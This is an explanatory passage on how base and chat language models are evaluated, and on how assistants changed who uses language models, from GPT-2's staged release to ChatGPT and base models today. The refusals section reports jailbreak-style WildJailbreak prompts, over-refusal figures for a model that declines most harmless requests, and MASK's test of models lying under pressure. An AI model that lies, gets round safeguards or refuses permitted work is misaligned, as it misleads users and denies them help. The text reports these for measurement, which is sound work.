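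To distinguish leakage from a predictor with preferences, Nguyen proposes training models into distinct characters other than the usual Assistant and checking whether the coin flip follows each character's tastes. This might not be decisive, because the training could change the predictor along with the character. A stronger test would also change the character without further training. Researchers could train one copy of a base model to prefer spreadsheet work and another to prefer comforting people, using only the Assistant's turns. Neither task is harmful, so a general aversion to harmful text couldn't explain the result. They would then run the coin flip on each copy twice, once as trained and once with a system prompt giving the Assistant the opposite taste. If the tilt reversed with the prompt, it would come from whichever character was active. If the tilt stayed the same, even though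 the Assistant now chose the other task when asked, the preference would belong to the predictor.

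## How are the two kinds of model evaluated?

The coin-flip experiment measures the probabilities a model assigns to text that a researcher supplies. Many tests of base models work the same way, because a base model always has a next-token distribution, even when it doesn't write a usable answer. In most tests of chat models, the model writes something and a program, a person or another model judges it. Both kinds of score can change a lot for reasons that have little to do with ability.

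### Predicting unseen text

Perplexity, the basic test of a text predictor, should be measured on text from outside the training data. Comparing perplexities can mislead when two models have different vocabularies. Suppose one model splits a phrase into three tokens and gives each a probability of 1/16, while another splits it into four and gives each 1/8. Their perplexities are 16 and 8, but both give the whole phrase a probability of 1/4,096, so they predict it equally well.

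Bits per byte avoids this problem by dividing by the length of the text itself:

bits per byte = −log₂ p(text) / number of bytes.

Both models score 12/12 = 1, and a lower score is better. *Byte Language Models* (2026) applies this measure to 18,523 documents that the Olmo 3 team set aside, from sources including books, Reddit, code and Wikipedia. On enwik8, a sample of Wikipedia, Radford and colleagues reported 0.93 for GPT-2, 1.16 for the smallest of their four models and 0.99 for the best earlier system.

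The choice of text also matters. The Olmo 3 team wanted to measure how well base models predict real chatbot conversations, without favoring those that better predict chatbots' writing style. They compared a 1-billion-parameter base model with its fine-tuned version to find the tokens that fine-tuning had made much more likely, then excluded those tokens and everything the users wrote. The remaining tokens should depend more on content than on style.

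### One question scored three ways

Suppose a base model gets the question "What is the main cause of ocean tides?" with three possible answers. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Answer | Characters | Probability of the text | Log probability per character | Probability of the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. underwater earthquakes | 22 | 0.0001 | −0.42 | 0.36 |
| B. wind | 4 | 0.02 | −0.98 | 0.31 |
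| C. the Moon's gravity | 18 | 0.01 | −0.26 | 0.29 |

To score the full text of the answers, a researcher gives the model the question followed by "Answer:" and computes the probability of each answer coming next. The prompt doesn't include the list of options. "Wind" gets the highest probability, partly because longer answers have more tokens and each additional token lowers the probability.

Dividing the logarithm of the probability by the number of characters reduces this advantage. For "the Moon's gravity", the result is ln 0.01 / 18 ≈ −0.26, the highest of the three, so the model now gets the question right.

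To score the letter, the researcher puts all three options in the prompt and compares only the probabilities of "A", "B" and "C". This imaginary model hasn't learned to match letters to answers and gives "A" a slightly higher probability, so its answer is earthquakes, the third different answer it has given to the same question.

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, describe another correction for answer text, which compares the answer's probability after the question with its probability after "Answer:" alone:

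score = ln [ p(answer | question) / p(answer | "Answer:") ].

This helps when the right answer is an unusual phrase. "Whirlpool bath" is less likely than "bathtub" whatever the question is, and the division corrects for that. No correction of this kind works for "none of the above", because the model's input doesn't include the other answers.

The method makes a large difference for real models too. Gu and colleagues collected published scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. With 25 solved examples in the prompt, Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 60.2% by answer text and 78.6% by letter. The older Llama 2 13B scored 59.4% and 67.6%. Llama 3 8B's lead was therefore 0.8 points by answer text and 11 points by letter.

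Neither method is always better. One 7-billion-parameter OLMo model scored close to chance on letters until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, although its answer-text scores were already rising. Later in training, its letter scores kept improving while its answer-text scores levelled off.

### How developers test base models

OLMES, a set of rules from the Allen Institute for AI, standardizes these choices. It specifies the exact prompt for each test, five hand-picked examples with a balanced mix of answers, and the correction to use when scoring answer text. Researchers score each model by both answer text and answer letter and report the better result. This counts knowledge that a weak model can't yet show by choosing a letter, but a single column of results may mix two kinds of score.

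A fixed standard makes results comparable, but it doesn't show that its choices are the best ones. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, tested six Norwegian models that differed only in their training text. They used two plausible setups, and 12 of the 15 pairs of models changed order. The training text that ranked first under one setup ranked last under the other, so a developer choosing data for a larger model could have made opposite decisions depending on the setup.

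Qian and colleagues then looked for setups whose scores rise steadily during training, clearly exceed guessing and rank models consistently. For 26 models with 2 billion parameters each, the probability of the correct answer worked much better than accuracy, which doesn't show gradual progress because it changes only when the correct answer overtakes the others. For three models with at least 7 billion parameters, accuracy and letter scoring became much more useful. At both sizes, five examples worked better than none, and several prompts worked better than one. The researchers acknowledge that a steady score can still measure something narrow.

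*Olmo 3* describes a similar division by size. For small experiments, the team measured bits per byte on correct answers, including human-written mathematics solutions and working programs. Small models may solve none of these problems but still differ in how well they predict the solutions. For larger models, the team used a broader suite in which the model writes its own solutions to mathematics and programming problems, usually after a few worked examples. The whole collection has 43 tests, more than four times as many as for OLMo 2.

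The team used about 23,000 scores from 70 models to group tests, partly by whether they ranked the models similarly. It dropped some yes-or-no tests because models kept switching between answering mostly "yes" and mostly "no" during training. A test that is useful for small models can also be less useful for larger ones. *Signal and Noise* (2025) divides the spread of scores among comparable models by the random variation in one model's score late in training. For SocialIQA, a test about everyday social situations, this ratio was 8.73 at 1.5 billion parameters and 1.95 at 32 billion.

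Developers can also tune their training to the tests they run during development. The Olmo 3 team set aside four tests that it didn't run on its models before release. Walsh and colleagues had argued that every developer should hold back some tests and say which ones.

### Written answers and checkable instructions

The Olmo 3 team evaluated its post-trained models only with tests in which the model writes an answer, because people use chat models that way. A program removes the reasoning, finds the final answer and compares it with the correct one. The program has to recognize many ways of presenting an answer, or it will mark some correct answers wrong.

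Other requests have no single correct answer but include instructions that a program can check. IFEval, which Google researchers introduced in 2023, has about 500 such prompts. One might ask for a reply of at least 400 words that uses a particular word three times. By the strictest measure, a model passes a prompt only if it follows every instruction in it. A model that independently follows each instruction 90% of the time would pass a prompt with three instructions 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time.

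IFEval scores don't depend on taste, but they leave out most of what makes an answer good. A 400-word reply full of errors passes if it has the required length and words.

### Human votes

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare models' answers. A visitor writes a prompt and sees answers from two models. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of the answers, declaring a tie or marking both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

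Arena turns the votes into ratings using the Bradley–Terry model, the same rule that reward models use. On the usual scale, the probability that a voter prefers model A to model B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Equal ratings give 50%. A lead of 100 points gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)) ≈ 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that this is close to the rule's original use in ranking sports teams. Each model is like a team that plays many matches, whereas a reward model has to score answers it has never seen in any comparison.

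Ratings show only how models compare with each other. If voters become harder to please, as the title of *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* suggests, every model can get more "both are bad" votes while the gaps between ratings stay the same.

Voters write the prompts themselves, so Arena covers a wide range of real requests. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which introduced the platform, checked the variety of the prompts and the quality of the votes. But voters may not know which of two confident answers is true, even though they can easily see which is longer or better formatted.

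Companies can also exploit the leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Arena let a few preferred companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the score they liked best. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points.

Some of this gain can come from luck. If the ratings of ten identical models had random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 15 points too high on average. A gain of 100 points would need much larger errors or real differences between the versions. Choosing a better version is reasonable, but publishing only the highest score misleads readers, particularly if rivals had only one attempt.

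### Model judges

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so many tests use a language model as the judge. MT-Bench has 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up, and GPT-4 originally scored the answers. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes such judges as a scalable way to approximate human preferences.

Model judges may favor whichever answer comes first. A common remedy is to run each comparison twice, swapping the order the second time, and count a win only if the verdict stays the same. Judges may also favor their own writing. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, who introduced MT-Bench in 2023, found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and an early Claude model gave its own about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference, and the researchers had too little data to be sure of the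 effect. It is plausible, though, because chat models assign unusually high probability to their own text.

AlpacaEval, which also uses a model as the judge, has a version that estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were the same length. This reduces the reward for padding but not for bold type and lists. In an appendix to *Olmo 3*, the team admits that it doesn't love the style of high-scoring models but needs the attention a good score brings. The passage appears to parody a chatbot, opening with "Certainly!" and listing pros and cons.

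*Olmo 3* also shows how a judge can influence both training and testing. GPT-4.1 chose the better and worse answers for some of Olmo 3 Instruct's preference data, then judged the finished model on AlpacaEval. A model trained on one judge's preferences should score well with that judge, whether or not people would agree. A judge from another company, or a sample of human ratings, would be a better check.

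### Refusals and honesty

A test of refusals has to include harmless requests, or a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything. XSTest combines 200 unsafe prompts with 250 safe ones that sound similar, such as questions that use a violent word in a harmless sense. WildJailbreak does the same with prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The table gives WildJailbreak results from *Olmo 3*, with the average of the two percentages in the last column.

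| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-V2 70B Instruct | 99.6% | 5.7% | 53% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12.6% | 100.0% | 56% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 71.7% | 92.3% | 82% |

K2-V2 and Qwen3 have similar averages, but K2-V2 refuses nearly everything in this test and Qwen3 refuses almost nothing. K2-V2 still scored 87.9% on XSTest, so it doesn't refuse every request that contains an alarming word. The elaborate style of the WildJailbreak prompts seems to trigger its refusals. HarmBench alone wouldn't have revealed this problem, because it contains only harmful requests, and K2-V2 scored 99.7% on it.

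Honesty is harder to test than accuracy, because a model that repeats a misconception from its training data is wrong but not necessarily lying. MASK, a 2025 benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, therefore uses two kinds of prompt for each question. A neutral prompt establishes what the model treats as true, and another gives it a reason to say something else. MASK counts an answer as a lie only when it contradicts the model's neutral answer. TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, can't distinguish lies from mistakes.

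### Whole jobs

The tests so far mostly score single answers or short conversations. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives real paid freelance projects to AI agents, which are models that can use software and work through many steps. The score is the percentage of projects on which evaluators judge the agent's result at least as good as a human professional's.

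The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, but that figure is more than a year old and a poor guide to what agents can do now.

The index comes much closer to measuring economic usefulness than a multiple-choice test does. However, its results depend on the tools available and how long the agent works, as well as on the model. Each project also ends in a defined product, so the index leaves out much of what employees do, such as deciding which projects are worth starting.

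### Leaked tests

A fixed test is less useful if its questions appear in the model's training data. In 2019, Radford and colleagues searched for eight-word sequences that appeared both in a test and in WebText, GPT-2's training text. On average, 3.2% of the sequences in common language-modelling tests also appeared in WebText, less than the 5.9% that appeared in the tests' own official training sets.

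The overlap had little effect on GPT-2's scores. Leaving out LAMBADA passages with any overlap lowered GPT-2's accuracy from 63.2% to 62.9%. About 15% of the news passages in CoQA, the reading test, were in WebText, and GPT-2 scored about 3 points higher on those. The CoQA questions can't have been in WebText, because they came out after its last links were collected.

A search for matching sequences can't find a paraphrase, though. "Write a function that flattens a nested list" and "Turn a list of lists into a single list" share no eight-word sequence, but the same program solves both. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for matches in meaning in all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its earlier training data. They used a program that compares meanings, then had a language model check the closest pairs.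 Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one match, as did 76% of the problems they took from the programming contest site CodeForces.

Standard filters missed nearly all of these matches. The best filter removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces matches, and all the filters together removed 0.57% of the MBPP matches. Spiesberger and colleagues also found that the data for Olmo's reinforcement learning contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic puzzle test. The Olmo team has since fixed this error.

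Programmers often need to flatten a list, so similar functions would be in the training data even if MBPP had never existed. Such matches aren't leaks in the usual sense, but they still make a high MBPP score weak evidence that a model can solve unfamiliar problems.

To measure the effect, they trained models on reworded problems from half of a test and then tested the models on both halves. Olmo 3's accuracy on MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles, rose by about 20 points on each half. Even when only 4 in 10,000 training items were reworded test problems, scores on the unseen half rose by 10 to 11 points. This doesn't mean that Olmo 3's published MuSR score is inflated by that amount. The search found no MuSR problems in Olmo 3's post-training data or in the sample of earlier data.

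Post-training can also bring back the effect of test data that leaked into pre-training. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued the pre-training of four small Qwen and Gemma models on 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, they put five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP tests into the first 2 billion tokens. That version's scores jumped, then fell almost to those of the clean version as training continued.

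They then gave both copies the same post-training, which contained no test problems. The leaked copy moved ahead again, by more than 2 points in most comparisons and by up to 4. After supervised fine-tuning, it was ahead only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, it also gained on two other tests, HumanEval and GSMPlus. Kocyigit and Yildirim take this as a sign of broader learning. The HumanEval result supports this reading better than the GSMPlus result, because GSMPlus consists of edited GSM8K problems. The error bars also don't cover chance differences between training runs.

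If larger models behave the same way, a base model can pass a leakage check and still give its chat version an unfair advantage. A researcher comparing the two would then credit post-training with a gain that partly came from the leak.

### Rules for a fair comparison

Four rules remove most of the avoidable differences between a base model's score and a chat model's.

1. Compare models from the same family, ideally a chat model and the base model it came from.

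2. Give each model the format it was built for. The base model needs solved examples or at least "Question:" and "Answer:" labels, with a stop sequence to end its answer. The Olmo 3 team ran many of its chat tests on base models with these labels. The chat model needs its own template, with any solved examples as earlier turns. Published results don't always follow this rule. *Ambient LLMs* (2026) tests its fine-tuned models with a chat template on IFEval and competition mathematics, but with plain text on GSM8K and MMLU. Wherever possible, both models should also write their answers, because a letter's probability gives a chat model no chance to reason first.

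3. Use several prompts, chosen in advance, and report the average and the range. Trying ten prompts on one model and keeping the best score gives it the same advantage as ten private entries on a leaderboard.

4. Take more than one sample, with the same decoder settings for both models. Lambert reports that scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, varied between runs of the same model with a standard deviation of 1.48 points. The difference between two single runs therefore has a standard deviation of 1.48 × √2 ≈ 2.1 points, and a gap of 4 points could be chance. Averaging four runs of each model halves that uncertainty. Repeated samples also allow a comparison by pass@k, which can favour the base model even when the chat model wins on a single attempt.

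## How did the turn to assistants change who uses language models, and for what?

For most of 2019, few people outside OpenAI could run the full GPT-2. OpenAI announced it on 14 February but published only the smallest of the four models, and held back the largest until 5 November. The early users were mostly programmers, researchers and hobbyists. By December 2026, about 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI had apparently stopped selling base models to the public.

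### Releasing GPT-2 in stages

OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. It therefore withheld the three larger models, the training text and the training code. It knew that other groups could build something similar, but expected that holding them back would limit how many did so at first and give researchers time to discuss the risks. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

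Some critics thought the danger was exaggerated. The Next Web argued that OpenAI had only made a text generator bigger and better, and that sending material to selected journalists in advance had led to many stories about an AI too dangerous to release. Others said withholding the model would do little good. The engineer Chip Huyen told MIT Technology Review that the work was easy to replicate, though she thought staged release might set a useful precedent. Researchers also complained that they couldn't check results without the code and training details.

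The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that OpenAI was right to withhold the full model because fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended the decision by saying that the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that someone had to create them if none existed.

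OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter model in May and the 774-million one in August, and gave several universities early access to the largest. Huyen was evidently right about replication. In its August update, OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that two graduate students at Brown University also replicated it that month, though neither had a background in language modeling.

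The universities' research gave some support to OpenAI's fears. In a Cornell study, a person first picked out the better GPT-2 articles, as someone running a propaganda campaign might. In one group of readers, 72% found these articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

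Detecting such text was hard. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest model's output, but the company thought a working system might need to be at least 99.9% accurate. To see why, suppose 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-written, and a detector is right about 95% of both kinds. It catches 95 of the 100 but also flags 495 of the 9,900 human articles, so 84% of the articles it flags are human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag only about 10.

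*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's follow-up report, describes online discussions about misusing GPT-2, but the participants seemed to have little technical understanding, and the discussions had declined by the May release. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

This result doesn't settle the argument, because the largest model had been unavailable for most of the period. A lack of misuse could mean that the delay had worked or that it had never been needed. OpenAI also acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat. The Cornell study suggested that the final release was a small step. Readers gave text from the full model an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the model released in August and 6.07 for the one released in May.

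### Writing documents for a model to finish

The first popular products built on GPT-2 used it to continue text, as it had been trained to do. In May 2019, the programmer Adam King launched Talk to Transformer, a free website that continued whatever text a visitor typed. Deep TabNine, released that July, suggested completions for lines of computer code. The writer Gwern Branwen fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on poems from Project Gutenberg, an archive of out-of-copyright books, and published verse that the model generated in the same style.

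AI Dungeon, which the student Nick Walton released in December 2019, used the full-size GPT-2, fine-tuned on text adventures. The player typed an action, the program added it to the story, and the model wrote what happened next. This suited a completion model because odd turns of events can be welcome in a game, and factual accuracy mattered less than in a news summary.

OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020. Slashdot's *Trillions of Words Analyzed, OpenAI Sets Loose AI Language Colossus*, quoting Bloomberg, describes the service as the company's first commercial product, called "the API". The API took a piece of text and returned a continuation. Until November 2021, developers had to join a waiting list to use it.

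Someone who wanted help with an email to a landlord had to write the start of a suitable document:

```
Below is a short, polite email from a tenant asking a landlord to repair a broken boiler.

Subject: Boiler repair
Dear Ms Hill,
```

The user also chose a temperature, a maximum length and a stop sequence. If the email came out too long, the user had to write a second prompt that a shorter version would naturally follow, perhaps by pasting in the first email and adding the heading "Shorter version:". Programmers could hide this work inside a product, as AI Dungeon did, but each product handled only the tasks its maker had planned for.

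### ChatGPT and the general public

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A user could now write "Ask my landlord to fix the boiler, politely" and then "Make it shorter." The chat template and post-training replaced the document that the user would otherwise have had to design. Users still had to explain what they wanted, but they no longer had to think about where such a text might appear on the web.

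Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its release. Assistant training alone can't explain this. OpenAI had made its InstructGPT models the default in the API in January 2022, and Talk to Transformer had offered GPT-2 on a free web page since 2019, but neither reached a mass audience. ChatGPT combined assistant training with a free web page, and its model was much better than GPT-2. Instruction following was probably necessary for such wide use, but its effect can't be separated from those of price, quality and publicity in this history.

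Later figures count weekly users, which is a stricter measure than monthly users.

| Date | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | 700 million |
| February 2026 | more than 900 million |
| December 2026 | about 1.2 billion |

The first figure comes from Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, and the other two from Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. About one weekly user in twelve now pays. In February, OpenAI had reported 50 million paying subscribers, excluding business accounts. A Chinese news report from DoNews, *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, gives a further 9 million paying business users for that month. With those included, the total has grown by about 70% since February.

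As the number of users grew, their demographics also changed. In the first few months, about 80% of active users whose first names suggested a gender had typically masculine names. By June 2025, the share was 48%. Use was also growing faster in low- and middle-income countries than in rich ones. Adults under 26 still sent nearly half of all messages from adults.

### What people ask for

Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, had language models sort about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025 by purpose, without any person reading them. Nearly 80% of use fell into three groups:

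- **Practical guidance** is advice that depends on the user's situation, such as a training plan for a new runner. It also includes tutoring, which makes up about 10% of all messages.
- **Seeking information** means asking for facts that would be the same for anyone, such as the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon.
- **Writing** covers emails, documents, translations and summaries. About two thirds of these messages ask ChatGPT to change text the user has supplied.

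Assistants made it easier to use language models for tasks such as editing and advice. GPT-2 could add to a draft but was less suited to revising one, because the web pages it was trained on rarely show a draft followed by a corrected version. Someone seeking advice has to describe a situation and often correct the first answer, which is natural in a conversation but awkward in a document that the user must keep rewriting.

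Most growth came from outside work, as these daily message counts show.

| Kind of message | June 2024 | June 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 213 million | 716 million | 3.4 times |
| Not work | 238 million | 1,911 million | 8.0 times |

Most of the shift came from existing ChatGPT users who began to use it for other things, and only a small part came from new users with different habits. Writing was the most common purpose of work messages, at 40%.

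Games and role play, an early success for GPT-2, accounted for only 0.4% of messages. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9%, which was still about 50 million messages a day at the volume of June 2025. Another study from 2025 ranked therapy and companionship as the leading use of generative AI, but it relied on posts its author collected from forums and articles. People are more likely to post about an emotional conversation than about a reworded email, so a random sample is better evidence of what is common.

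Programming made up 4.2% of messages, which seems low for a technology that programmers adopted early. The study covered only ChatGPT's consumer plans, so it missed companies' accounts and coding tools that use OpenAI's models through the API. The share also depends on who uses the product. Anthropic had found that about a third of work-related conversations with Claude concerned programming. In the ChatGPT sample, programming could account for at most about 16% of work-related messages, even if every programming message was for work.

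The study's figures also predate the latest change, in which assistants act as agents. An agent's model still generates tokens, but some of them are commands that a program carries out, and the results go back into the context. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced Dots, agents that keep working after the user closes the chat. Each works on a dedicated computer in the cloud and can use over 4,000 apps, according to Keverenge's *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December, gives the example of a television whose price drops by $300 a few weeks after the user buys it. ChatGPT in 2022 responded only when the user asked, but this agent detects the price drop unprompted, checks whether the shop refunds the difference and, once the user approves, starts the claim.

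### Who still offers base models?

OpenAI started to move away from completion models in 2023. That July, it labeled its Completions API "legacy" and said it had no plans to release new public models through it. In January 2024, it replaced the original GPT-3 base models with two successors, babbage-002 and the larger davinci-002. On the information page for davinci-002, OpenAI describes the model as "not trained with instruction following" and recommends a chat model for most customers.

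OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of models due for retirement, gave 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for both. A later version of the list, with notices up to 10 November, no longer includes them among upcoming shutdowns, so OpenAI has almost certainly switched them off. Microsoft, which also offered davinci-002 through its Azure cloud service, lists it as retired since January 2025. OpenAI suggested gpt-5.4-mini or gpt-5-mini as replacements, but these are chat models, so they are no substitute for anyone who needs a base model.

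The shutdown is a loss for research. Milička and colleagues had chosen davinci-002 as their main base model because it was relatively free of chatbot text, and nobody can now repeat their experiment through OpenAI's service. By contrast, anyone with a copy of GPT-2 can keep running it, because OpenAI published its parameters after once considering the model too risky to release.

Other developers still publish base models for people to download. Mistral AI released base versions of its Ministral 3 models in December 2025, and the Allen Institute for AI provides the Olmo 3 base models along with versions saved during training. AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base followed in 2026. Alibaba released several Qwen3 base models, but none for the 32-billion-parameter version. Anthropic's researchers have published experiments on the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but customers can use only post-trained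 Claude models.

A researcher can still get a capable base model, but usually has to run it on rented or owned hardware. This is easy for a model the size of GPT-2 but expensive for one with 80 billion parameters. The public can use the strongest closed models only as assistants.

### Who still wants them?

The most obvious users of base models are people who train their own models. A company may want an assistant with its own style, or a model that only sorts medical records and never chats. If it starts from another developer's chat model, it also inherits that model's refusals, tone and reduced variety. Researchers who study post-training need a model that hasn't been through it, and projects such as nanochat let them build one cheaply. OpenAI is also leaving the fine-tuning market, and from 6 January 2027 even existing customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs through its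 self-service platform.

Social scientists also use base models to simulate survey answers. In a 2023 study, the political scientist Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 short first-person descriptions based on real participants in American election surveys. Each description ended partway through a sentence about the person's vote, and the researchers compared the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to the candidates' names. A completion model suits this method because the aim is to predict what a particular person would say, including answers that an assistant would treat as unwise. Base models also predict people's choices slightly better than their chat versions do, though neither can safely replace a real survey.

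Some writers prefer base models because the text is less predictable and sounds less like a chatbot. They usually generate several continuations, keep the best one and go on from there. Loom, a program by janus, displays the alternatives as branches of a tree, so a writer can return to an earlier point and try another direction. Writers who work this way have to discard a lot and be willing to edit what they keep. This is more work than asking a chat model for a story, which would explain why the practice has remained small.

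Interpretability researchers, who study how a model's internal calculations produce its output, often use the smallest GPT-2, called GPT-2 small. It has 124 million parameters, so it runs on an ordinary laptop. Each of its 12 layers has 12 attention heads, units that perform the attention step in parallel, and the 144 heads are few enough to test one by one. Many researchers have already studied it, so new results are easy to compare with earlier ones.

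In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), Michael Hanna and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The next token should be a number above 32, since a war can't end before it starts, and the model gave most of its probability to such numbers. To find out which parts of the model were responsible, the researchers replaced selected internal values with those from a sentence in which the first year ended in 01. If replacing a part's values raised the probability of an impossible year, that part had carried information about the starting date.

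They found that a few attention heads in the middle layers pass information about the first year to the end of the sentence. The second processing step in each of the last four layers then raises the scores of later years. These parts alone kept about 90% of the model's preference for possible dates. The same mechanism worked in other kinds of sentence, so the model hadn't simply memorized the dates of wars. But it also favored later years when the sentence gave the year an event ended and the model had to fill in the year it began, which should be earlier.

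This explains one behavior of GPT-2 in far more detail than a test score could, and it shows that a text predictor can learn a simple numerical comparison without being taught to. It is much weaker evidence about how a current chat model compares numbers, since such a model may be thousands of times larger. Researchers have to check whether it uses anything similar.
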